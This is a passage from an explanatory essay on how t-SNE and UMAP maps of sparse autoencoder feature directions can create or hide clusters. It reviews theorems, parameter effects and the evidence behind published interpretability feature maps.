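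They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that already lay on a flat ring, starting from their correct positions. UMAP should ideally have left the points in place, but it squeezed the ring's width almost to a line because it pulled linked points much closer together than they really were. One type of worm cell also formed a thin thread in UMAP, although it varied clearly in two dimensions on a simpler map. A thread of features on a UMAP map may therefore come from a broad patch of directions.

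More repulsion would not necessarily make better maps. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) describes a version of UMAP that optimises the stated loss without sampling, and Damrich and Hamprecht report that its layout flew apart. They suggest that UMAP works well because sampling reduces the total repulsion to about the same size as the total attraction.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

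We saw that adding a constant to all of a direction's cosines doesn't change its t-SNE affinities. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* uses a more general form of this result, which holds for vectors of any length. Adding a constant to every squared distance between different points leaves the affinities unchanged, and therefore the possible layouts too. Multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change them either.

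Suppose a dictionary has two equal families, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two members of the same family and 0 between members of different families. The squared distances are 1 within families and 2 between them. A second dictionary has cosines of 0.01 and 0, which give squared distances of 1.98 and 2. Multiplying the first pair of distances by 0.02 and adding 1.96 gives the second pair, so t-SNE cannot distinguish the two dictionaries.

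The silhouette score measures how well separated each dictionary's clusters are. For each point, it is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. A score of 1 means perfect separation and a score near 0 means almost none. The first dictionary scores 0.29 and the second 0.005.

Theorem 3 of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* extends this to any clustered dataset. For every factor ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with the same possible t-SNE layouts but a silhouette score only ε times as high. Corollary 4 gives inputs with scores arbitrarily close to 0 that can all produce a map with a score of 1.

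The paper also shows how to make such impostor datasets by shrinking all the squared distances and then adding 1 to each. It applies this method to measurements of 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. The t-SNE maps of the original and the impostor were essentially indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. Many users first reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. This step breaks the exact equality, but the paper still reports datasets of very different cluster strength with similar maps.

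UMAP's picture of the impostor cells was also qualitatively unchanged, though the clusters changed places. If UMAP measures distance as 1 minus the cosine, a constant added to all the cosines cancels exactly when UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. If it uses straight-line distance, the constant cancels only approximately, but the neighbour lists stay the same because the order of the distances doesn't change.

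An impostor also preserves the order of every point's neighbours. A check that compares only neighbour lists, such as counting how many of a point's neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the original space, would give the same result for both datasets. Telling the datasets apart requires comparing their cosines.

Points that are nearly all the same distance apart are the most troublesome case. Shrinking the differences between distances can bring any dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, where all distances are equal. Near-simplex inputs can therefore yield every layout that t-SNE could produce for any input with the same number of points (Lemma 6). It follows that any two such layouts, say one with five clear clusters and one with none, can come from datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage (Theorem 5). In the paper's demonstration,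 differences of about 1% produced very different maps of 200 almost equidistant points.

Adding a single point can also change a map. In an experiment with 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, adding one point at the overall mean made the two clusters disappear from the t-SNE map. The new point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters considerably. A decoder direction along a component that all features share could have a similar effect. If every other direction had a cosine of 0.2 with that component, as in the earlier example of hubs, that feature would be the nearest neighbour of more than half the dictionary.

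Isolated points are hard to recognise on either kind of map. Theorem 9 limits how far a t-SNE layout can separate one point from the rest. For large datasets, the gap between them can be at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest of the map (or 3.27 units, if the rest is less than one unit across). This is because even the most isolated of n points has at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity, which pulls it toward the others. In the paper's experiments, the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and UMAP tended to place outliers inside clusters. A feature unrelated to any other in the dictionary may therefore appear to belong to a group.

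### What this means for random directions

These theorems show that certain datasets exist. The datasets are specially constructed, usually in nearly as many dimensions as there are points. The dictionary with cosines of exactly 0.01 and 0 needs 4,096 dimensions for its 4,096 directions and could not exist in 512. Because random directions are nearly equidistant, some dataset very similar to a random dictionary would give a map with perfect clusters, but the theorems don't show that a typical random dictionary would.

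A theorem in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) implies that t-SNE should not split typical random directions into clusters. As the dimension and the number of directions grow together in a certain way, the layout with the lowest possible loss puts nearly all the points in one tiny ball. If the directions were exactly equidistant, their points on the map would all coincide.

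The theorem assumes that every point has the same fixed scale σ, but t-SNE chooses each point's scale to give the requested perplexity. With σ = 1, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.16 would have only 1.17 times the affinity of a direction at a right angle. All pairs would attract almost equally, so a map with every point in the same place would represent them fairly. When the scale is set for a perplexity of 30, the ratio is about a million. The theorem also describes the best possible layout, and the algorithm may stop at a different one. For both reasons, the theorem is a poor guide to what an ordinary map of random directions looks like, but it does show how strongly the choice of scale affects the map.

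### When the rescaling helps

Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance is often useful. Suppose each point consists of a signal, such as the centre of its family, plus independent noise in thousands of dimensions. The noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes that amount. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* describes an experiment with points drawn from two true clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became more nearly equal, but the t-SNE map still showed the two clusters. A method that reproduced the distances faithfully would have made the clusters increasingly hard to see.

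There are also proofs that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that the points in each such cluster contract towards one another during early exaggeration. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) note in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that this alone does not guarantee a useful map, because all the clusters could contract onto the same spot. They proved that the clusters also end up apart, provided they are roughly round and far enough apart in the original space.

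Both proofs use settings that differ from normal practice. Li and Mossel note that the theory multiplies the attraction by a number proportional to the number of points, which for a large dictionary would be far more than the usual 12. The proofs also describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but in Li and Mossel's experiments it changed significantly afterwards. Still, the proofs and the experiment in up to 4,000 dimensions make it likely that if a dictionary has large, well-separated families, the map will show them. However, the impostor datasets prove that a group on the map need not be a well-separated family.

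### Neighbourhoods that do not fit on a page

Showing a few large clusters is easier than showing every point's neighbours correctly. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) considers maps that place all linked points closer than some distance r and all unlinked points at least r apart. It proves that for almost all possible patterns of links between n points, such a map in Euclidean space needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 273 for 4,096 points. Data with obvious clusters has the same problem, because the neighbourhoods inside each cluster are just as hard to draw.

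The result for "almost all possible patterns" has limited relevance to feature maps, because a typical pattern links each point to about half of the others, while a nearest-neighbour graph has only about 15 links per point. Snoeck and colleagues' separate bound for sparse graphs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points. For 4,096 points with 16 links each, it gives a minimum of about 1.4 dimensions, which does not rule out a two-dimensional map.

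A map of random directions must either show false neighbours or move some true neighbours away. If the map places all 15 neighbours of a direction within a distance r of it, they lie in a disc that can be divided into six equal slices. Two points in the same slice are at most r apart, and 15 points in six slices form at least 12 pairs that share a slice. These pairs look like neighbours on the map, but in the random dictionary we expect only about one of the 105 possible pairs to be linked. The 16-member family avoids this problem because all its members are neighbours of one another.

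## What do these methods draw from data without structure, and how much do the settings matter?

Researchers can test what t-SNE and UMAP do with noise by mapping random points. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points from a 100-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. t-SNE spread the points into an even cloud with only slight differences in density at a perplexity of 30, but arranged them in what looked like dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2.

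The even cloud at perplexity 30 is the more accurate picture, because points drawn from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions lie close to a sphere and are roughly equally far apart. The clumps at perplexity 2 do not reflect any structure in the data, but someone adjusting the perplexity to bring out structure might mistake them for it.

### Why noise forms small clumps but seldom large islands

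The clumps come from linking each direction to very few neighbours. Suppose we link each of the 4,096 random directions in the running example only to its nearest neighbour. If B is A's nearest neighbour, A is also B's about half the time, so about half the directions form mutual pairs, or about 1,024 pairs. Following the links from any other direction always leads to one of these pairs, so the dictionary splits into about 1,024 groups with four members on average. A perplexity of 2 is only slightly less extreme than linking each direction to a single neighbour.

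With 15 neighbours, random directions no longer split into separate pieces like this. To form a separate island, a group would need nearly all of its members' neighbours to lie inside it. If we pick 400 of the 4,096 directions without looking at their angles, each has on average only one or two of its 15 neighbours in the group. Choosing the 400 for their closeness would raise that number, but not close to 15. We should therefore not expect random directions to form large islands surrounded by empty space at ordinary settings.

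Robinson and Pierce-Hoffman (2020), in *Tree-SNE*, tested larger sets of noise with their own variant of t-SNE. It arranges the points along a line instead of a page, repeats this many times and stacks the lines. Each new line uses a lower perplexity and a similarity curve with a heavier tail, which encourages smaller clusters, so clustered data produce a branching tree. With 5,000 points drawn uniformly from a cube in 100 dimensions, the tree did not branch until level 50, and the branches did not split again. Under the default settings for such a tree (100 levels and a starting perplexity of √5,000, or 71), the perplexity at level 50 would be only about 1.5, so the noise stayed together until the settings were extreme. This test used one-dimensional layouts, so it supports the result for ordinary maps only indirectly.

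Robinson and Pierce-Hoffman also scattered 5,000 random points over a flat plane inside the 100-dimensional space. This time they also ran ordinary two-dimensional t-SNE, at a perplexity they do not report, and the map appeared to show clumps. A flat plane can be drawn in two dimensions without distortion, so the clumps cannot come from reducing the number of dimensions. They probably appear because random points are denser in some places than others by chance, and t-SNE's attraction exaggerates the differences. If a family of decoder directions covers a smooth two-dimensional surface, clumps within the family could arise in the same way.

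Robinson and Pierce-Hoffman conclude from the tree-SNE results that the clusters their method finds in other data are unlikely to be artifacts of noise. This conclusion is reasonable for tree-SNE, but their flat-plane test shows that it does not apply to ordinary t-SNE maps.

### Bands, rings and pinched shapes

Bands and filaments appear under more specific conditions than clumps do. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists trajectories that don't exist in the data among the known distortions of UMAP and t-SNE, and simple examples by Wattenberg and colleagues show several ways line-like shapes can arise.

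Stopping t-SNE too early can distort the shapes of clusters. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" shows runs at perplexity 30 on two well-separated clusters, stopped after 10, 20, 60 or 120 steps. In some of these unfinished maps, the clusters appear as lines or even single points. The layouts were stable by 5,000 steps, but other datasets may need more or fewer.

t-SNE can also draw a ring when the data contains none. Wattenberg and colleagues generated two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one 50 times more tightly packed than the other. At perplexity 30, t-SNE correctly drew the tight group inside the loose one. At perplexity 50, it drew the loose group as a circle, because all its points are about equally far from the tight group. Someone who saw only this map could easily mistake the loose group for a one-dimensional chain.

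Uneven spread can also produce a band. In another example, the points came from a normal distribution in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. This cloud has an effective dimension of only about 2.4 by the formula given earlier. At low perplexity t-SNE drew clumps, and at high enough perplexity it drew an elongated shape. The elongation reflects the cloud's real shape, but the cloud contains neither clusters nor a thread of points. A band of decoder directions may likewise show only that the directions spread more along some dimensions than others.

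### Data designed to mislead

The examples so far used ordinary random draws or simple shapes. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* also tested data designed to produce misleading maps, including the 200 almost equidistant points whose t-SNE maps changed completely when their squared distances changed by at most 1%. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the same datasets.

Squared distances in a random dictionary vary by more than this, with a standard deviation of about 4.4% of their average in the running example. The designed changes have a large effect because they are coordinated. To create two clusters, every pair within a cluster must be slightly closer than every pair across clusters. In a random dictionary, the deviation of one pair is almost useless for predicting the others. The simplex experiment shows how little coordinated structure the methods need, but it doesn't measure how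 often noise looks clustered.

Random variation also makes such weak structure harder to see in a real dictionary. Suppose the 4,096 directions formed two equal families, with an average cosine of 0.01 within families and 0 between them, plus the usual random variation of 0.044. About 10 of each direction's 15 nearest neighbours would come from its own family, compared with 7 or 8 if there were no families. The difference would be statistically clear, but many links would still connect the two families.

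The single added point that erased two clusters in 2,000 dimensions is another worst case. It has this effect because it sits at the overall mean, where its squared distances to the other points are about half as large as those between the other points. The original experiment used 400 points, but the effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000. Lowering the perplexity strengthened the effect because the added point then received a larger share of every other point's affinity, reaching all of it at a perplexity of 1. The paper proves that in this case t-SNE cannot distinguish a certain dataset without clusters from another with a silhouette score of 0.42.

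The same attack works on real text data. The paper used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers, and added 220 points made by averaging articles across topics. These central points could halve the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map, while adding 1,100 distant outliers instead did not degrade the clusters.

If all decoder directions have length one, none can lie at the centre, so this exact effect cannot occur in a random dictionary. A direction along a component shared by many features could still have a similar effect.

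### Perplexity and n_neighbors

Low values of perplexity or n_neighbors break a map into small clumps, while high values bring out larger patterns but can merge groups. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two well-separated clusters at five perplexities. The maps showed both clusters at perplexities from 5 to 50, although the shapes varied. At 2, local variations dominated, and at 100, the clusters merged. They attribute the merging to a perplexity too large for the number of points.

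Higher perplexity can also place clusters more accurately relative to one another. One example had three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. Low perplexities made all the clusters look equally distant, while a perplexity of 50 gave a good sense of the true arrangement. At 100 the arrangement was still right, but one cluster looked much too small.

The apparent size of a cluster is unreliable at any setting. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density, so two clusters came out at about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. A compact family of decoder directions can therefore look as broad as a loose one.

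De Bodt and colleagues treat n_neighbors as UMAP's equivalent of perplexity and recommend trying several values, because each can reveal different aspects of the data. They also cite research in which people preferred eye-catching maps, and this depended partly on how clearly the classes were separated. A researcher who tries ten settings and publishes the most striking map is therefore likely to favour exaggerated clusters. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried, which at least lets readers judge this risk.

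### min_dist

UMAP's min_dist changes the map's layout but not the neighbour lists or link weights. A smaller value lets linked points move closer together, which makes clumps tighter and the gaps between them more obvious.

Raising UMAP's min_dist from 0.1, the usual default, to 0.5 roughly triples the target distance between two linked points, even though the data are the same. In the earlier example, a link with a weight of 0.31 had a target similarity of 0.98. Two points reach that similarity at a distance of about 0.09 units with the lower setting and about 0.28 units with the higher one. A clear gap on a map with a small min_dist is therefore weak evidence of separation in the original space.

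### Distance measure and vector length

De Bodt and colleagues note that most methods use straight-line distance by default and that cosine or another measure may suit some data better. For decoder directions of length one, straight-line and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order, so choosing between them has little effect on a feature map.

The choice between cosine and straight-line distance matters a great deal if the vectors have different lengths. The squared straight-line distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, which is 2 if both have length 1 and 1.64 if one has length 0.8. In the running example, a direction's typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.16 and a squared distance of 1.68. A single vector 20% shorter than the rest and perpendicular to them would therefore be the nearest neighbour of more than half the dictionary.

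This would accidentally recreate the central point that disrupted the two clusters. Scaling the vectors to length one or using cosine distance prevents it.

### Starting layout and random seed

To test the effect of the starting layout, Zhang and colleagues ran t-SNE from five random starts on 2,000 points from a single normal cluster. After each run, they let the points drift along a smoothed version of t-SNE's attractive forces to expose any hidden subgroups. All the points drifted to one spot in three runs, to two spots in another, and to two spots and a loop in the remaining run. When they averaged the forces from the five runs, all the points drifted to a single spot. The data had no subgroups, so the ones that appeared came from the starting layout. They became visible only after the extra drifting step, so the experiment does not show that ordinary t-SNE maps split a single cluster.

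Structure in real data was more consistent. Ten random starts on images of handwritten 1s and 5s produced between one and 12 subgroups of 5s, but similar handwriting styles often reappeared. Agreement across runs is therefore useful evidence of structure even when the number of groups varies.

Many programs initially place the points according to their first two principal components instead of at random. De Bodt and colleagues say that modern implementations benefit from such informative starts. Zhang and colleagues report a finding by Kobak and Linderman that t-SNE and UMAP give similar results when they start from the same layout. If a t-SNE map and a UMAP map of the same dictionary are arranged differently overall, the starting layouts may be the reason.

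Starting from principal components makes the overall arrangement repeatable, but it can still be arbitrary. For 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the first two principal components hold only about 0.7% of the total variation according to random-matrix theory, so the starting arrangement would represent almost nothing about the data. The first two components held 49% of the variation in two sets of cells that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, but only 6.6% in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. This percentage is worth checking for a dictionary before interpreting the positions of distant groups.

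Changing the random seed can unpredictably change where groups appear and whether a continuous shape breaks. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2 on points along a knotted loop. Two maps showed an unbroken circle, and three had false breaks. At a perplexity of 50, all five maps looked identical apart from symmetry.

Repeating a map with several seeds can reveal accidents of the layout, but not directions that are close in the dictionary by chance, because two random directions with a cosine of 0.2 are neighbours in every run.

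### Reducing dimensions before mapping

De Bodt and colleagues write that researchers often apply principal component analysis (PCA) first, to remove noise. They kept the leading 50 components of their own cell data, but they warn that PCA can change the results, especially if it discards much of the variation.

By the same theory, reducing our 4,096 random directions to their first 50 principal components would keep only about 16% of their variation. The shortened vectors behave roughly like random vectors in 50 dimensions, so the typical cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.16 to about 0.48. Most of a direction's original 15 nearest neighbours would no longer be among its 15 nearest.

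Reducing the vectors from 512 dimensions to 50 helps more if real families lie mainly along the leading components, because it then removes unrelated variation. But the resulting cosines can't be compared with those of the full vectors. A cosine of 0.48 would be extraordinary between random directions in 512 dimensions but is unremarkable after the reduction.

### Number of points

A fixed perplexity covers a smaller share of the data as the number of points grows. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to about 0.7% of a dictionary of 4,096 features but 0.02% of one with 131,072. Maps of larger dictionaries made with the same setting therefore tend to emphasise finer detail.

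When Wattenberg and colleagues put 50 points in each of their three unevenly spaced clusters, a perplexity of 50 showed the distances between clusters well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did. They suggest that perplexity has to increase with the number of points, but a dataset with clusters of very different sizes may have no single suitable value.

The choice of points also affects which groups appear. Zhang and colleagues found around eight subgroups of handwritten 5s when they mapped the 5s together with 1s and applied their drifting step, but only four when they mapped the 5s alone. They could not explain the difference. Removing dead features from a dictionary, or mapping only the features on one theme, could similarly change the groups among the remaining features.

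### Clustering the finished map

Some researchers run a clustering algorithm on the UMAP coordinates to get an objective list of groups. The algorithm uses only the positions on the map, so its clusters reflect any distortion in them. If UMAP has created a false gap, the algorithm will probably divide the points there, so its agreement with the map doesn't independently confirm that the groups are real.

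It can also assign unrelated points to groups, because no clustering of the map can separate the outliers that UMAP has placed inside clusters.

De Bodt and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to colour and label their UMAP map of Wikipedia paragraphs. They state that these clusters only annotate the picture and should not be used for further analysis. They also advise against any computational analysis of two-dimensional maps and recommend clustering higher-dimensional data instead.

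An increasingly common compromise is to reduce the data to 5 or 10 dimensions with UMAP and cluster the result. De Bodt and colleagues call the early results promising but say the approach needs more validation. The extra dimensions give neighbourhoods more room, which should reduce false neighbours. But they cannot restore the differences in cosine that UMAP removes by rescaling each neighbourhood before it chooses any positions.

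### Real clusters that fail to appear

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are present in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, examined five datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points. Each had many more strong neighbour links within clusters than between them, but the t-SNE maps did not show these clusters. Three maps looked like a single diamond filled with small groups, one was nearly a ball, and the map of the largest dataset was a tangle.

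Yang and colleagues tried to fix the three smallest cases by varying the perplexity from 10 to 150, changing how heavy the similarity curve's tail was, and using two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes revealed the main clusters, even though the other algorithms usually reached a lower loss. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, and its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. The problem was therefore the loss that t-SNE minimises, and running it for longer would not have helped.

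The proofs from the previous section that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters do not rule out such failures. One proof assumes that every pair of points in a cluster has at least a certain affinity. Yang and colleagues found that 23% of the pairs within clusters violated this condition in a standard set of object photographs, and 48% in a set of handwritten digits. Long or curved clusters can violate it because their members can be far apart while still being connected through other members.

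These datasets are larger than many dictionaries, and even a perplexity of 150 covers less than 0.3% of 58,000 points. The result is therefore most relevant to maps of very large dictionaries at default settings. If such a map shows only small groups, those groups may still belong to larger families.

### The dispute over exploration

Researchers disagree about whether maps with these distortions are useful even for exploring data. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring single-cell data, and they recommend methods that target a particular hypothesis.

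Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but they measured how well the maps preserved neighbourhoods and known cell classes, and found that the maps could provide biologically relevant information. The title refers to Chari and Pachter's claim that the maps are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

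The disagreement is largely about whether a map should preserve neighbours or distances. De Bodt and colleagues measured both on four datasets, using the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map retained and the correlation between original distances and distances on the map. t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while distances were best preserved by PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to reproduce them.

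The set of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs is the most like a sparse autoencoder dictionary of the four datasets. A language model had turned each paragraph into a vector of 768 numbers. The distances between paragraphs were nearly equal, and PCA and MDS produced fuzzy maps without useful structure. t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as mathematics and video games, and t-SNE also separated smaller ones, such as individual countries. For data of this kind, a map that preserves distances as well as possible may show nothing of interest.

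De Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders, as long as nobody bases a definitive claim on a map. They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism, even though forcing data into discrete groups can distort it even more than a map does. Their review is not neutral, because its authors include Kobak, who co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and McInnes, who co-created UMAP.

The defence is partly convincing for feature maps. Chari and Pachter's objection is decisive against reading distances off a map, but many readings of feature maps concern only neighbours. Preserving neighbours doesn't by itself make those readings informative, because random directions also have nearest neighbours that a map could preserve well. Agreement with known classes is better evidence, provided that the classes come from what the features respond to and that nobody used the map to define them.

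## How were the published feature maps made, and what were they checked against?

To interpret a feature map, a reader needs to know its settings, which directions its makers included, and what they compared it with. Some published maps combine several dictionaries, and others leave out most of the features.

### The maps in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues' first map shows all 4,096 features of the 512-dimensional dictionary A/1 and all 512 features of a smaller one, A/0. Their second map adds the 16,384 features of A/2, for a total of 20,992 points. Both maps use cosine distance and an n_neighbors of 15. The min_dist is 0.05 on the first and 0.01 on the second, both below the usual 0.1, so gaps stand out more.

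The team drew the second map to check an earlier observation. From the texts that activate each feature, it had identified families such as base64 and Arabic script. The number of base64 features grew from one in A/0 to three in A/1 and many more in A/2, an effect the team calls feature splitting. The clusters for these two families are better evidence than clusters named only after someone sees them on a map, because the families could have turned out to be scattered. The team also describes many other tight clusters, but nothing indicates that it defined them in advance.

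The first map came with a list of clusters, made by reducing the directions to 10 dimensions with UMAP and then running HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups, with a minimum cluster size of 3. A one-dimensional UMAP set the order of the feature list. Because UMAP rescales every neighbourhood before HDBSCAN runs, three features that are neighbours by chance, with cosines of 0.15, could pass as a cluster. The map, the clusters and the order of the list all depend on UMAP, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

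Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights, which had no learned structure, and compared how interpretable its features were with those from the trained transformer. But both of the maps they list come from the trained transformer.

Uniform random directions might also be too simple a comparison for this dictionary. The 512 neurons in the transformer's layer never have negative activations, so any two activation vectors have a cosine of at least 0. Four times during training, the team replaced the directions of dead features with activation vectors that the SAE had reconstructed badly. The replacements therefore started with a shared component. Training continued for 900,000 steps after the last replacement, so the component may have faded.

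### Several dictionaries on one map

Mapping several dictionaries together can create groups that no single dictionary contains. Suppose dictionaries A/0, A/1 and A/2 each learn the same feature once, and the three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.9. Their other neighbours are chance matches, with cosines of about 0.14 to 0.18.

With n_neighbors set to 15, each copy has 14 links. UMAP gives the two links to the other copies a weight of 1. The other 12 links get about 0.16 each, because all the weights must add up to 3.91. UMAP therefore pulls two copies together about six times as often as it pulls a copy along a one-way link to a chance neighbour. The map will show a tight cluster of three points, although each dictionary has only one such feature.

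Feature splitting has a less obvious effect. Suppose a broad feature in the small dictionary corresponds to three narrow ones in the larger dictionary, and its direction is their average. If the narrow directions have a cosine of c with each other, the broad one has a cosine with each of them of

√((1 + 2c) / 3)

For c = 0.2 this is 0.68. Even if the narrow directions were perpendicular, it would be 0.58, and the broad feature would be the nearest neighbour of all three. The joint map would then draw the narrow features towards a common point, while nothing would draw them together in a map of the larger dictionary alone. Real broad features need not be exact averages, but Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a small dictionary's features cover roughly the same territory as the finer ones.

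The base64 family does not depend on this effect, since A/1 alone contains three base64 features with similar directions. To check other groups, a reader can count how many members come from the same dictionary, or map the largest dictionary by itself. Comparing the joint map with a map of independent random dictionaries would not reveal the problem, because random dictionaries contain no copies or broad versions of each other's features. The real map would look more structured even if no single real dictionary contained any families.

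Copies can also appear within a single SAE. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided an SAE into smaller ones, called experts, with a router that sends each activation to one of them. They trained these Switch SAEs on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 Small, where activations have 768 dimensions, and used t-SNE to visualize the overall arrangement of the features. One expert cannot use another's features, so a concept that occurs in inputs to several experts may need a copy of its feature in each. A map of a Switch SAE with 16 experts and 24,576 features is in effect a joint map of 16 dictionaries with 1,536 features each.

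Mudide and colleagues measured the copying in the original space as the share of decoder directions whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour is above 0.9. The share was zero in ordinary SAEs with the same number of features and 5% to 10% in Switch SAEs, where it decreased as the SAE used more features per token.

An ordinary SAE is a better comparison here than a random dictionary. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15, so a comparison with random directions could only have ruled out chance. The comparison with an ordinary SAE also shows that the copies come from the division into experts.

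### Cosine neighbours and positions on the picture

Templeton and colleagues published an interactive UMAP map of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In the section that introduces the map, they do not report n_neighbors, min_dist, or whether it includes dead features, which made up about 65% of the largest dictionary.

Much of the argument in *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not depend on its feature map. The paper examines what the closest features to three chosen features respond to, measuring closeness by cosine similarity across dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. The paper concludes that distance between decoder directions roughly matches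 how related the concepts are.

UMAP distortion cannot explain a ranking by cosine similarity. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the nearest neighbours of a random direction would not tend to be about the same city. The group does not depend on combining dictionaries either, since the largest dictionary alone had eleven San Francisco features. The middle one had two and the smallest had one.

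Elsewhere, Templeton and colleagues interpret positions on a two-dimensional map. Around an immunology feature, they describe a cluster about weakened immune systems at the top. From there, the features shift to specific diseases in one direction and to microscopic parts of the immune system in another, while legal and social immunity lies well apart at the bottom. Around a feature for inner conflict, they describe balancing tradeoffs as close to legal conflict and far from guilt.

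Closeness to the central feature can justify including these features in the picture, but it does not determine how far they are from one another. Showing that the legal immunity features are separate from the medical ones would require the cosines between the two groups, which the section does not report.

Readers also cannot work out what cosine to expect by chance, because Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size for commercial and safety reasons. The three dictionaries contain about 38.8 million directions. If all of them were random, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour would typically be about 5.5/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.09 for d = 4,096 and 0.06 for d = 8,192.

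The three neighbourhoods are selected examples, so they show that meaningful neighbourhoods exist but not how common they are. Anthropic concluded more broadly, in an article for the public, that the model's internal organisation of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat" to human notions of similarity. This is reasonable for the neighbourhoods shown if the SAE has recovered the model's own directions. Anthropic also suggested that this organisation might explain Claude's ability to make analogies. Neighbour lists cannot test that explanation, which would require changing the directions and seeing whether the model's analogies change.

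### Selecting features before mapping them

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by Team Steer, presents maps of public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The team ran HDBSCAN on the decoder directions themselves, using cosine similarity, so UMAP had no influence on the clusters. HDBSCAN labels directions outside any dense group as noise, and it labeled more than 90% of the features in every Gemma layer this way. In GPT-2 Small, the team could place at most about 35% of the features in clusters, and only one layer reached that share.

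The team then removed the noise and mapped the remaining features with UMAP, without reporting its settings. They present the maps as evidence of structure in the feature space, but admit that the large share of noise naturally raises some suspicion about the results.

This kind of selection can make almost any data look clustered. Suppose we scatter 1,000 points at random along a line, with an average gap of 1 unit, and keep only points in runs of at least three whose gaps are all below 0.2. About 87 points remain, in about 27 runs. The runs are about 0.2 units wide on average and 37 units apart. The remaining points look clustered because we deleted the points between the runs, even though the original data had no clusters.

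HDBSCAN uses a more complicated rule, but it also keeps points with unusually close neighbours and discards those in between. The team required at least three features per cluster and set a distance threshold of 0.3. In the standard software, this threshold only stops the algorithm from splitting clusters more finely, so it does not guarantee cosines above 0.7. Random directions also contain triples closer to each other than to the rest, but the post does not report how many clusters HDBSCAN finds in a random dictionary.

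The inputs that clustered features respond to are better evidence than the maps. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, one cluster has 17 features, all for compass directions, including four for north and five for west. Another cluster, in layer 5, contains features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday". Features that were close only by chance would not form such groups. However, the post discusses only five clusters, and judging by their numbering, layer 5 alone has more than 1,200. Without a random sample of clusters, readers cannot tell how many are equally coherent.

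Even coherent descriptions can be misleading. The team asked GPT-4o mini to explain each of 11 features in another cluster. Some explanations mentioned cooking, and others punctuation or numerical values. When the model described all 11 together, its explanation was about cooking. The team sees this as a sign that groups are easier to interpret than single features. They may be right, but a language model will probably suggest a theme for almost any 11 features. Descriptions of randomly chosen groups would show how often this happens.

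The team also compared maps across layers of GPT-2 Small. The maps for layers 1 to 3 looked similar, as did those for layers 4 to 6, and the team suggested that the clusters evolve from layer to layer. But UMAP's overall arrangement depends partly on the starting layout, and HDBSCAN selected different features in each layer. Cosines between features in neighbouring layers would test that suggestion more directly.

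### Ball mapper, a graph in the original space

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, select features by meaning instead of closeness. They start from lists of concepts, one of which has 1,448 entries in 53 categories such as food and mammals. They then search the written explanations of about 65,000 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B for matches. A feature qualifies if the text embeddings of its explanation and the concept have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

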